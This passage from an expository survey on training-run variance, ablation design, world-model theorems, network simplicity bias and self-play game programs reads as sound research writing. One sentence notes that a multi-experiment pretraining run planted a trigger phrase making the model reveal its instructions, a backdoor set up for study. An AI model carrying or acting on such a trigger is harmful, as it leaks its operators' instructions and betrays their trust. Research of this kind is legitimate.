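The outcomes in such cases fall into two groups instead of spreading around an average. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks with hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many network sizes, some runs did well and the others did badly, with few in between. Almost no runs at those sizes scored near the average, and a single run can't show that there are two groups.

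Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, distinguish between a trained model and the procedure that produced it. To study the procedure, they pretrained BERT 25 times, changing only the initial weights and the order of the text. On top of each model they trained systems that work out whom a pronoun refers to. The accuracy of these systems hardly varied, at 62.6% give or take 1.2 points, but their gender bias varied widely. The correlation between a system's bias about an occupation and official statistics on how many men and women work in it ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. Even runs of the same arm can therefore perform equally well and still differ in what they have learned.

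Sellam and colleagues also tested a remedy for the bias. They trained each of the 25 models further on text in which they had randomly swapped "he" and "she" and similar words. The average correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.26. The ranges for the altered and unaltered models overlapped, but comparing each altered model with its own unaltered version showed a fall in most pairs and made the result clear (p = 0.001, where p is roughly the chance of a difference this large or larger if the treatment does nothing).

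They then trained another 25 models on the altered text from the beginning, and these averaged 0.19. The new models had no twins, and the further fall from 0.26 was not significant (p = 0.13). That p-value allows for chance in both the runs and the choice of 60 occupations in the test. Allowing for chance only in the runs gives p = 0.005, which looks like strong evidence, while allowing for it only in the occupations gives p = 0.053, which looks almost significant.

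*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is more reassuring. It added 45 training runs to the Pythia family so that five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, had ten runs each. Accuracy followed much the same course in all but two of the fifty runs, and probes found similar linguistic information at similar stages of training. But the runs agreed only moderately on individual multiple-choice answers, scoring about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Broad averages seem to be stable, but particular behaviours seem less so. These behaviours include most of the structures whose origin is in dispute, such as a self-referring signal or a habit of checking.

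The seeds in *PolyPythias* set both the initial weights and the order of the training data. Baherwani and colleagues' runs appear to come from this collection, so the differences they attribute to initialisation may partly come from data order. This doesn't matter much for an ablation, because either source of chance can mislead a team that trains too few models. Fixing the seed doesn't remove chance entirely. When Melis and colleagues retrained a model with the same seed, the results varied almost as much as with different seeds, because the hardware didn't always do arithmetic in the same order, which changes the rounding.

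Many pretraining studies still have one run per arm because of the cost. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) acknowledges this and reports a partial check. Three runs started from the same checkpoint, 90% of the way through training, and used different text for the last tenth. Their average scores varied by only 0.1 points. But the runs shared their initial weights and the first nine-tenths of training, so the check could not have detected a difference that arises early.

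### Three runs or ten

A small number of runs can mislead. Suppose mathematics has no effect on the habit of checking, which appears in half of all runs with or without it. The team trains three models per arm, and later seven more.

| Runs with the habit | First 3 runs | All 10 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Full corpus | 3 of 3 | 6 of 10 |
| Mathematics deleted | 1 of 3 | 5 of 10 |

After three runs per arm, the habit seems to be three times as common with mathematics as without it. After ten, there is almost no difference. With three runs per arm, chance alone produces a gap this large (two or more runs, in either direction) 22% of the time. With ten, it produces a gap of at least the same proportion (seven or more runs) 0.3% of the time.

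Small samples can also hide real effects. If mathematics raised the share of runs that show the habit from 30% to 80%, the habit would still be no more common in the full-corpus arm in 17% of experiments with three runs per arm. With ten runs per arm, this would happen in 1.3% of experiments.

The team should decide in advance how large a gap between the arms will count, as Sellam and colleagues recommend. With ten runs per arm, it might credit mathematics only if the habit appears in at least five more runs with it than without it. When mathematics has no effect and the habit appears in half of all runs, this rule wrongly credits mathematics 2% of the time. It detects the rise from 30% to 80% in 62% of experiments. With three runs per arm, the only rule that is about as strict requires the habit to appear in all three runs with mathematics and none without it, and it detects the same rise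 in just 18% of experiments. So ten runs are enough for a fairly dependable answer about a large effect, but a small effect needs many more.

The rule should also set the number of runs. A team that stops after three when the result looks good, and continues when it doesn't, will find effects that aren't there. The rule should also say how to treat runs that go wrong. Both outliers in *PolyPythias* were among the ten largest models, and both had sudden jumps in prediction error during training. If the team in the example dropped two such runs from the full-corpus arm, and neither had the habit, the frequency there would rise from 6 in 10 to 6 in 8. Dropping them may be reasonable, but not if the team decides to do so after seeing which runs have the habit.

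### Restoration, doses and leaks

If removing the mathematics removed the habit, putting the mathematics back should restore it. The team can return the deleted text to the reduced corpus and train again from scratch. This catches mistakes in preparing the data, such as a filter that also damaged other documents. The team can also take the models that lack the habit and train them further on mathematics, while a matching set gets the same amount of other text. Each model then serves as its own comparison. If the habit doesn't return with this second method, the result is hard to interpret, because the mathematics may have come too late. Timing did not seem to matter greatly in Sellam and colleagues' experiment, where further training on the altered text produced about 70% of the reduction achieved by training on it from the start.

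Pre-pretraining, a short round of training on artificial data before any language, adds an ingredient instead of removing one. Baherwani and colleagues tested it with four seeds per arm. Because the extra round gave those models more training in total, the researchers included it when measuring how early an ability appeared. Models with the extra round still tended to learn to repeat earlier text sooner than models that started directly with language. The researchers caution that four seeds give little statistical power when runs vary so much.

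An ablation with graded doses compares several amounts of the ingredient instead of only all and none. A faulty filter or an unlucky seed could produce a difference between two arms, but would be unlikely to make the effect grow steadily with the dose. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, mixed answers to test questions into a language model's training text. Answers that appeared four times inflated the model's score on those questions by about one percentage point, and answers that appeared 144 times inflated it by 19.

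A dose can also change how many runs succeed rather than how well each one does. Zhao and colleagues reset the final layers of a small pretrained language model to random values and trained it further on news mixed with multiple-choice questions, 80 times for each mixture. With 5% questions, most of the 80 models scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format. With 10%, they split into two groups, one scoring near zero and the other at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. With more than 20% questions, all 80 scored around 25% or higher. A single run per mixture would have shown a sudden jump at a point that depended on the random seed.

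*Leakage* occurs when supposedly excluded information enters by another route. Mathematics appears in physics papers, comments in computer programs and instructions for halving a recipe. It can also enter through text written by another language model that has learned mathematics. Searching for known documents is not enough to detect leakage. When Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated an earlier experiment on memorisation, their model completed 74.4% of the test passages word for word, although none of those passages had appeared word for word in its training text. An audit should therefore test what the ablated model knows about the subject as well as search the corpus.

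Leakage matters more when the habit survives the deletion than when it disappears. The leaked text may be the reason it survived, so the team can't yet claim that the habit doesn't depend on mathematics. If the habit disappears despite the leakage, the deletion still made a difference.

### Many experiments in one run

Repeating every arm soon requires too much compute. One run of *The MultiBERTs* took four and a half days on 16 specialised chips, for a model that is tiny by current standards. Ten runs on each of the five corpora in the example would take 225 days on the same chips, not counting any retuning.

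Bordt and Pawelczyk propose sharing the cost of training by running many data experiments in a single training run. They retrained OLMo-2-1B, an open language model with 1.5 billion weights, on 210 billion tokens, with ten experiments built in. One inserted facts about fictional entities, another replaced a little of the text with arithmetic problems, and a third planted a trigger phrase that makes the model reveal its instructions. The inserted text replaced ordinary text, so the total amount stayed the same. The ten experiments together changed 1.8% of the tokens. On 10,000 questions unrelated to the experiments, the new model answered 55.15% correctly, and a matched model trained without the experiments answered 55.51% correctly. The run also reproduced the main findings of five earlier studies that had each trained models separately.

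The saving depends on the experiments not influencing each other. Write Yᵢ(S) for the outcome of experiment i in a run that contains the set of experiments S. Bordt and Pawelczyk call the experiments independent if, for every experiment i and every set T of the others,

Yᵢ({i}) has the same distribution as Yᵢ({i} ∪ T).

The result of experiment i should not depend on which other experiments share its run. To test this with little compute, the researchers take a partly trained model and continue its training for a few steps, with about 1% of the text coming from a single experiment. They then measure the outcomes of all the experiments, and repeat the procedure for each of the others. The test can detect dependence. For instance, training on the answers to an easy science exam raised the model's score on a harder one by 6.2 points. The test found no significant influence among the ten experiments,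 though it wasn't suitable for the one on word-for-word memorisation. A few steps of training may also miss influences that take a whole run to build up.

The method is not suited to large removals. Bordt and Pawelczyk advise against experiments that change a significant part of the data, because these may alter the model's overall behaviour and so interfere with the other experiments. Deleting a tenth of the corpus would probably alter it that much. They also advise caution when two experiments target similar behaviour. This rules out comparing a task demand with a human prior, since both could cause the same structure and may well interact.

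Putting several experiments in one training run also doesn't increase the number of runs. Bordt and Pawelczyk trained one model at each of four sizes, so all ten results at a given size come from the same initial weights and the same order of text. If an ability appears in only half of all runs, ten experiments in one run are no better than one at revealing that.

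## What theory says about when a task forces a structure

A training experiment covers only the few set-ups that researchers try. A mathematical proof that no agent can do well at a task without a certain structure would apply to every set-up. Such proofs exist for one important structure, a *world model*, which is knowledge of how an environment behaves that is good enough to predict what will happen next.

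Researchers have long disagreed about whether capable agents need a world model. In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the good regulator theorem, which people often take to mean that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, point out that the theorem shows only that some optimal controller responds to each state of the system in a fixed way, and even a controller that always does the same thing meets that condition. In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour does not require an explicit internal one.

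### Two proofs about world models

Richens and Everitt consider an agent that observes part of its environment and makes one decision. The environment consists of variables that influence one another, and some of them determine how good the decision is. The environment then changes in a way that might fix a variable at one value, shift it by a constant or make it noisy. The agent learns what has changed but can't retrain. A doctor is in this position after moving to a ward where every patient has received a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. She knows about the treatment, but she can't make random decisions to see what happens.

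Richens and Everitt prove that if the agent makes the best decision after every such change to any of the variables, its decisions determine the whole causal structure behind the outcome. This includes all the probabilities, and relations between variables that the agent never observes. If its decisions fall slightly short of the best, they determine an approximate model, with errors that grow in proportion to the shortfall. Conversely, anyone who has the model can work out good decisions from it.

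The proof assumes that the best decision depends on how the environment behaves, because otherwise there would be nothing to learn. It covers "almost all" environments. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as one where a variable changes how much another fluctuates but not its average, and so does not affect the best decision. The most restrictive assumption is that the decision does not affect the variables that determine its outcome, which excludes most games and robots. Richens and Everitt expected that the proof could do without this assumption. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper in which, according to its title, the result holds "even under mediation", meaning when the decision does affect those variables.

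In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) study an agent that acts repeatedly in one environment and can pursue many goals. The environment has a finite number of states, the agent always sees the current one, and it can get from any state to any other. The probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between sequences. For example, a robot may have to either repair a machine in several steps or find an engineer.

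Let n be the largest number of sub-goals in a sequence that the agent can handle. Let δ be its failure rate, which means that for every goal up to that length its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. If P is the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain other state, the agent's choices determine an estimate of P whose error is at most

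√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

If P is 0.3 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.22 for goals with 11 sub-goals, 0.07 for 101 and 0.02 for 1,001. An agent that succeeded only a tenth as often as the best possible one on goals with 1,001 sub-goals would still have to encode P to within 0.07. The guarantee is weaker relative to P when events are rare. If P is 0.01 and δ is 0.1, the error for goals with 101 sub-goals can be as large as 0.015, so the agent need not encode that the event can happen at all.

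The proof recovers the probability from the point at which the agent switches from one goal to another. For example, a robot might push a door ten times, with each push having a 0.3 probability of opening it. The robot may choose between two goals, that the door opens at most r times or that it opens more than r times. The goals require different first actions, so the robot's first action reveals its choice. If r is 0, the robot should choose "more than r", because the door will open at least once with probability 97%. The door opens at most twice with probability 38% and at most three times with probability 65%, so an optimal robot switches to "at most r" at r = 3.

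Someone who sees only the switch can infer that P lies between 0.26 and 0.36, because for any other value an optimal robot would have switched elsewhere. With 100 pushes, the range is about 0.01 wide. An imperfect robot may switch too early or too late, but it would fail too often if it were far off, so its switch still gives a rough estimate. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome gives a complete model. Richens and Everitt use a similar method in their proof, looking for mixtures of changes at which the best decision switches.

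This result depends on the length of the goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be optimal for goals that concern only the next step without encoding these probabilities, because it has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. One-step goals are therefore a natural control in an experiment on world models, since they use the same environment but don't require the agent to encode the probabilities.

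### What the proofs leave open

The proofs are about the agent's *policy*, the rule that maps its observations and goal to actions. They don't require anything inside the agent to resemble the environment. An enormous table listing the right action for every history and goal would satisfy the 2025 theorem, but it would contain a world model only in the sense that someone could calculate one from its entries. A probe might find no such model. Richens and colleagues say they have proved that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan.

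The form of the encoding may depend on constraints that have little to do with the task. Networks can carry the same information in many ways, such as spreading each quantity over many units or giving each quantity its own unit. Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, argue that a few simple facts about brains rule out many of these. Neurons cannot fire at a negative rate, and firing uses energy. Models that combine such limits with the requirements of a task predict what single neurons respond to. Artificial networks have these limits only if someone builds them in.

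What the world model must contain also depends on what the agent has to do. Suppose two features of the environment vary together at the same moment because one causes the other. An agent can pursue any goal in that environment knowing only how they vary together. It needs to know which one is the cause only if it must cope with changes to the environment itself, as in Richens and Everitt's theorem. So it is incomplete to say that a task requires a world model without specifying the range of goals or changes the agent must handle.

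Nobody can test an agent on every goal or every change, so it is hard to tell whether real systems meet the assumptions. Richens and colleagues ran their procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals of every length tested, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover them. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents mastered longer goals, at about the rate the theory predicts. This suggests that good average performance may be enough for the procedure to work, though an environment with 20 states is very small. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment, and its proof needs a narrower range of goals.

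The most important gap in both proofs is that they don't establish where a world model came from. They assume an agent that already performs well, and apply however it came to do so. An agent that meets their conditions must encode a world model, whether it was built on a pretrained language model or started from random weights. Finding a world model in the pretrained agent is therefore no evidence that its task training produced it. The proofs also don't imply that training will produce a competent agent. Richens and Everitt note that training for good performance across many environments creates an incentive to learn a causal model, but that the agent can't learn one if the training data doesn't contain enough information to identify it.

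### Harder tasks and fewer solutions

Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, make a looser argument that applies to any structure. They call task A harder than task B if every solution to A also solves B. Task A then cannot have more solutions than B, so two systems that solve A independently are more likely to resemble each other. Cao and Yamins call this the *contravariance principle*, because harder tasks have fewer solutions. For example, very different networks could tell two geometric shapes apart on a grey background, while far fewer could sort photographs of real scenes into 1,000 categories.

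A light with two switches is a simple enough example that every solution can be listed. In the easy version of the task, the switches always match. A network can follow any of four rules to meet the task's requirement, which is to turn the light on when both switches are on and off when both are off.

| Rule | Both off | Only left on | Only right on | Both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both must be on | off | off | off | on |
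| Either is enough | off | on | on | on |
| Follow the left switch | off | on | off | on |
| Follow the right switch | off | off | on | on |

Adding the requirement that the light stay off whenever the switches differ leaves only one rule, "both must be on." It also forces a structure, because the network's output must now depend on both switches.

Having fewer solutions doesn't always make them more alike. Suppose the added demand is instead that the network give the same output in both mixed cases. This leaves "both must be on" and "either is enough", which disagree in both mixed cases, while two rules picked from the original four disagree in only 1.3 of them on average. Cao and Yamins admit that the principle is a tautology and don't claim that any task has a unique solution. They offer it as a heuristic and advise researchers to study hard, realistic tasks rather than simplified ones.

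Even when only one rule is left, networks can carry it out in different ways. One network might detect that both switches are on, while another detects that at least one is off and reverses the answer. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, try to prove that hard tasks limit this variation too. They call two networks weakly aligned at a layer if weighted sums of one network's activity, plus constants, reproduce the other's. The networks are strongly aligned if their individual units correspond one to one, apart from scale.

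The main idea is easiest to see with the *ReLU*, a common unit that outputs zero for negative input and passes on positive input unchanged. Its response has a kink at zero, and weighted sums can't smooth out a kink or move it. If two networks are weakly aligned both just before the ReLUs of one layer and just before those of the next, their kinks must coincide, and so must the units that produce them. This holds only for units that the networks use to solve the task. If a layer has 100 units and no network of that design can solve the task with fewer than 60 of them, at least 60 must match.

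Yamins and Nayebi also prove that if two networks agree in their final layer and neither has redundant units, they match unit for unit in the layers before it. There are exceptions, but weights picked at random have zero probability of producing one. They conclude that convergence is probably inevitable for minimal solutions to sufficiently hard tasks. They leave open whether real networks are minimal in this sense, and whether training, which does not pick weights at random, tends towards the exceptions.

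Yamins and Nayebi defend minimality by arguing that a network may use most of the units in each layer even if it has far more weights than its task seems to need, as trained networks often do. They also cite experiments by Ann Huang and colleagues, in which harder tasks made the activity of recurrent networks more similar across seeds but their weights more different. Harder tasks may therefore determine what a network computes much more than how its weights compute it.

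If training runs that differ only in their seeds converge on the same structure, that is some evidence that the task forced it. But the runs also share an architecture, and they may agree because it favours that structure.

### What a network favours before training

In the easy version of the switch task, something other than the task must determine which of the four rules a network follows. Consider a network with a single unit, which multiplies each switch value by a weight, adds a constant and turns the light on if the total is positive. Many such networks can be generated by drawing the two weights and the constant uniformly at random between −1 and 1. When "on" is coded as 1 and "off" as 0, 14% of the networks that solve the task follow the rule "both must be on", and 29% follow each of the other three. When "off" is coded as −1 instead, "both must be on" and "either is enough" each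 account for 21%. Some rules are therefore more likely than others before any training, and how likely each is depends on a coding choice that looks like mere notation.

*Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) applied the same method to larger networks, which take seven yes-or-no values and give one yes-or-no answer. The seven values can form 128 different inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible rules, or about 3 × 10³⁸. After training on 64 of the inputs, about 2 × 10¹⁹ rules still fit perfectly. A learner that picks one of these at random does no better than chance on the other 64 inputs. Trained networks do much better when the correct rule is simple.

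A rule counts as simple here if the list of its answers has a short description. A list that alternates between yes and no is simple, while most random lists are not. The probability that random weights produce a rule f falls exponentially with its complexity K(f), roughly within the limit

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where a and b are constants. This bias matters because the number of rules grows exponentially with complexity. Without it, the simple rules that fit the training data would be lost among the complex ones.

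Mingard and colleagues varied the strength of the bias to test whether it explains the networks' success. They used tanh units, which have an S-shaped response, and weakened the bias by drawing the initial weights from a wider distribution. The networks with the weaker bias also fitted the training data perfectly, but they made many more errors on new inputs when the correct rule was simple. When the correct rule was very complex, both kinds of network did badly. Even the weaker bias made the simplest rules about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average rule.

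The bias toward simple functions depends on the network's architecture. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) drew random weights for many architectures and measured how complex the resulting functions were. Networks of ReLUs almost always produced simple functions, whatever their depth or weight size. With tanh or sine units, the functions became more complex as depth and weight size increased. Two common components made functions simpler: residual connections, which let signals bypass a layer, and layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activity to a standard range. The number of units per layer made no difference. An untrained copy of the language model GPT-2 also produced fairly simple sequences, and replacing its units with other kinds changed how simple those sequences were.

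These preferences can determine what a network learns from a task. Teney and colleagues trained networks on pictures that contained a handwritten digit and a coloured band, either of which was enough to predict the answer. Networks that favoured simple functions relied on the colour. Those that recognised the digit best favoured functions of intermediate complexity. All the networks had the same task and data, so whether a network recognised digits depended on its architecture.

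A strong preference for simplicity can also prevent learning. On the more complex versions of an arithmetic task, ReLU networks fitted the training examples perfectly but failed on new ones, while some networks with other units succeeded after tuning. A team that tried only ReLUs might have concluded that a network can't learn this arithmetic from scratch. Teney and colleagues worked mostly with small networks, and they don't rule out that the optimiser adds its own biases.

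### What "minimal starting conditions" can mean

Even in an experiment that starts from minimal conditions, a network needs some bias, meaning an initial preference for some functions over others, to generalise to new cases. We therefore can't assume that everything in the finished system comes from the task. Teney and colleagues built a network with almost no bias, which had no preference between smooth and rapidly varying functions. With random weights, its functions looked like white noise. It could be trained but was practically useless because, like Mingard and colleagues' random learner, it had too little bias to generalise.

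Random initial weights don't remove the bias either. Teney and colleagues started training from weights that already represented a complex function, but an architecture that favoured simplicity still did not reach a complex solution. ReLUs, residual connections and layer normalisation are standard parts, so researchers may not think of them as assumptions. Teney and colleagues suggest that they became popular because they worked well on real-world data. If so, using them builds some human knowledge of such data into a network before it is trained.

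It makes more sense to call a set-up minimal with respect to a particular structure, meaning that it does not favour that structure over others that would do the task equally well. A general bias towards simple functions may fail this test if the structure is the simplest solution. For example, one signal that an agent uses for its own state in every situation may be simpler than a separate signal for each situation. If so, the bias helped to produce the single signal, and the task might not have produced it in a network that favoured complex functions.

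Researchers can test for this by repeating the experiment with other kinds of units, initial weights and input codings, retuning the settings each time. If the structure appears only with ReLUs, the task and the ReLUs produced it together. If it appears in every version that learns the task, the task is more likely the cause, although all the versions might share some bias that nobody varied. A proof like that of Richens and colleagues can rule out a shared bias as the cause, because it shows that any agent that meets its conditions must encode a world model, whatever the agent's architecture. The architecture can then affect only whether training produces such an agent and what form the model takes.

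## Game players trained without human games

A program that plays a board game can produce its own training data, because the rules determine who has won. The best-known example is in Go, where two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid to surround territory. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human experts, then improved by playing against itself. In March 2016 it defeated Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles. AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned without human games, and AlphaZero (2018) extended the method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

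### How self-play works

AlphaGo Zero combines a network with a search. The network receives the current position, the seven before it and the colour to play. It outputs a probability for each move and a *value*, which estimates who will win. The search, a method called *Monte Carlo tree search*, uses these outputs to look ahead. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe the training as a loop:

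1. The network starts with random weights, so the first games are random play.
2. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations. Each one follows a line of play, favouring moves that have led to high values so far and moves that the network rates as probable but the search has rarely tried. When the line reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the average value of every move in the line.
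3. The program chooses its move according to how many simulations tried each one.
4. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner.
5. The optimiser adjusts the weights so that the network's probabilities move towards the search's preferences and its values towards the actual results.
6. The new network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over and generates the next games.

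In step 5, the optimiser minimises

(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖².

Here z is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and v is the network's value. For each move, π is the search's probability and p is the network's, and the sum runs over all moves. The last term keeps the weights θ small.

The loop works because searching ahead usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone. Training the network on those moves improves it, which in turn improves the next search. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated Lee Sedol, by 100 games to 0.

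### What else changed besides the human games

The score of 100–0 does not isolate the effect of human data, because the two programs differed in many other ways.

| | AlphaGo Lee | AlphaGo Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Start of training | Human expert moves | Random weights |
| Later training of move choice | Rewards from self-play | Imitation of its own search |
| Input | Stones and hand-designed features | Stones, recent positions and colour to play |
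| Networks | One for moves, one for values | One for both |
| Design | 12 convolutional layers | 20 residual blocks |
| Judging a position | Network and fast simulated games | Network alone |
| Search | Extra hand-designed rules for choosing moves | Simpler, without those rules |
| Training time | Several months | Three days |
| Chips used in the match | 48 | 4 |

Silver and colleagues measured the effect of two of these changes by training four networks on the same self-play games and giving each the same search. Residual blocks raised playing strength by over 600 Elo points, and using one network for both outputs raised it by about another 600. A player who is 600 points ahead wins about 97% of games.

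AlphaGo Master allows a closer comparison. It had the same network design, learning algorithm and search algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and kept the hand-designed features and the fast simulated games. In a tournament, AlphaGo Lee was rated 3,739, Master was rated 4,858, and a larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, was rated 5,185. Most of the improvement over AlphaGo Lee was therefore possible without removing human games from the training. AlphaGo Zero beat Master by 89 games to 11, but the cause could be the human games, the features, the simulated games or a difference in the amount of training.

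In DeepMind's announcement of AlphaGo Zero, Silver and Hassabis (2017) credit the new algorithm for most of the program's gain in power and efficiency. They also write that the method is stronger because the limits of human knowledge no longer constrain it. Master's rating supports the first explanation better than the second.

Silver and colleagues also trained AlphaGo Zero's network to imitate human moves from an online Go server. On professional games, this network predicted 54.3% of moves correctly, against 49.0% for the self-trained network. But the self-trained player defeated the human-trained one within its first 24 hours of training. The paper's table of results also shows that the self-trained player predicted the winners of professional games with a smaller error (0.177 against 0.207), but the main text states the opposite.

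This test holds the architecture constant, but it compares imitation with self-play, so more than the source of the data changes. The human-trained network learned from a fixed collection of games, while the other learned from games that kept getting better. To isolate the effect of human data, a team would run the whole self-play loop several times from random weights and several times from the human-trained network, keeping everything else the same.

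None of these doubts affects the claim that superhuman Go *needs no* human games, which AlphaGo Zero establishes on its own.

### Human concepts in the trained networks

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of what people know about Go. After 47 hours of training, the corner sequence it played most often was one that professionals also use, though it later preferred a variation that was new to people. But it learned some things in a different order from people. Human beginners learn early about ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero mastered them only late in training.

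In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for human chess concepts inside the network. They took many of the concepts from Stockfish 8, a chess engine whose programmers had written formulas for features such as king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). They wrote another 116 themselves. Then they trained a separate probe for each concept at every layer and at many stages of AlphaZero's training. The probes used positions from human games, which AlphaZero had not trained on.

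McGrath and colleagues also ran their probes on the raw input and on the untrained network, because a probe might succeed if a concept is easy to read from the board or if even a random network preserves the information. For many concepts, accuracy was low in both cases and stayed low until about 32,000 of the million training steps, then rose quickly. Across the network's 20 layers, accuracy usually levelled off by the tenth. In the study's preprint, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) report that the concepts developed in much the same way in a second training run.

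Self-play evidently made the concepts easier to read from the network. A probe can't show whether the network uses them, so McGrath and colleagues looked for closer evidence by predicting AlphaZero's value for a position from human concepts. When they used only the difference in piece counts, the best-fitting weights approached the conventional piece values, such as nine pawns for a queen, after about 128,000 training steps. With a wider set of concepts, the total value of the pieces mattered early, and king safety and mobility became important later. Imbalance, a concept that concerns the combination of pieces each side has, contributed almost nothing to the prediction, even though a probe could read it from the early layers.

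Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the researchers, reached a similar view before seeing the other results, by studying games between versions saved at different stages. He thought the version saved at 32,000 steps was much better at evaluating pieces than the one at 16,000, and that later versions mainly improved at evaluating king safety.

AlphaZero's first moves became less varied during training, while those in recorded human games became more varied over time. An untrained network gives White's 20 possible first moves nearly equal probabilities, with an entropy (a measure of variety) of 4.32 bits. After training, the average was 2.86 bits, as varied as an even choice among about seven moves. In human games recorded between 1400 and 1800, players almost always began by moving the king's pawn two squares, and the entropy was only 0.33 bits. By the end of the twentieth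 century, it had reached 1.87 bits in top-level play. McGrath and colleagues caution that the human records mostly come from relatively expert players, while AlphaZero's history includes its games as a beginner.

Some of AlphaZero's preferences also varied between runs. In the Ruy Lopez opening, Black has two main replies, which many experts now consider equally good. Two of four training runs produced a network that gave one reply a probability of more than 85%, and the networks from the other two runs preferred the other reply about as strongly. Every run acquired some grasp of what pieces are worth, so chess seems to require it, but the game does not determine which of these replies a network will prefer.

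### Teaching grandmasters new concepts

McGrath and colleagues' probes could find only concepts that people had already defined. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts without human labels. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines it rejected, and looked for a direction in the network's activity that separated them. Let z⁺ be the activity at one step of the preferred line, and z⁻ the activity at the same step of a rejected line. For a concept that the preferred plan promotes, they found the vector v with the smallest total of absolute entries such that

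v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step. Keeping the entries small pushes most of them to zero, so that the vector describes something specific.

The researchers kept a vector only if they could teach its concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that usually chose different moves in positions illustrating the concept. They trained this version on some of the positions and tested it on others, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder because activity from human games could reconstruct those vectors too well compared with activity from AlphaZero's games.

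Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first solved puzzles based on the remaining concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
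| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did no better on three and worse on two. In one puzzle, AlphaZero makes a bishop move that provokes Black into advancing a pawn, then retreats the bishop to the square where the grandmaster had wanted to put it immediately. The advanced pawn weakens Black's king enough that White can sacrifice the queen several moves later.

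The grandmasters may have learned only to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but think such experienced players are less susceptible to it. They ran a control with the student network, which learned more from positions that illustrated a concept than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. In the same control for people, a second group of grandmasters would study unrelated AlphaZero positions.

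If the concepts are new, they show that playing chess well can produce structure that people have not found in centuries of play. Such evidence would be even more useful for a system trained on human games, because it would point to structure that the system probably did not copy. But people may understand a concept and still avoid playing it, so its rarity in human games does not prove that it is new.

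### Marcus's objection

Besides convolution, Marcus counts the rules of the game, the structure of the board and the tree search as built in, all of which DeepMind's programmers supplied. DeepMind's earlier Atari system had none of these three. It received the pixels on the screen, the score and the available joystick moves, and had to learn the rest. Marcus thinks it plausible that this system could not have mastered Go without changes, and infers that AlphaGo's success comes partly from what its designers built in.

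Silver and colleagues list the knowledge built into AlphaGo Zero: the rules, a scoring method, an input that matches the grid, and the symmetries of the game. The list includes nothing about which moves are good. AlphaGo Zero also lacked the standard rule that stops Go programs from filling in their own eyes, the enclosed empty points that keep a group of stones alive. Its network design came from image recognition.

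The reply is convincing about the origin of strategic concepts. The rules of chess logically determine which moves are best, and so whether an exposed king is a danger. But the rules define the task, so a concept that a program works out from them is a product of task demand. Convolution and tree search may make such a concept easier to learn but, like the oxygen that Lorenz's stickleback needs, they can't supply the information it contains.

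Marcus's objection is stronger when applied to the form of the learned structure. McGrath and colleagues found 12 positions where their probe's estimate of Stockfish's score was much too favourable to White. In all of them, White could recapture Black's queen as part of an exchange. Stockfish's search continues further when pieces are being exchanged, so its scoring formula does not have to anticipate the recapture. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through the exchange, and McGrath and colleagues suggest that its network therefore had to learn to look ahead. If they are right, the network learned this partly because of the search people chose for it.

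### Diplomacy and the choice of conventions

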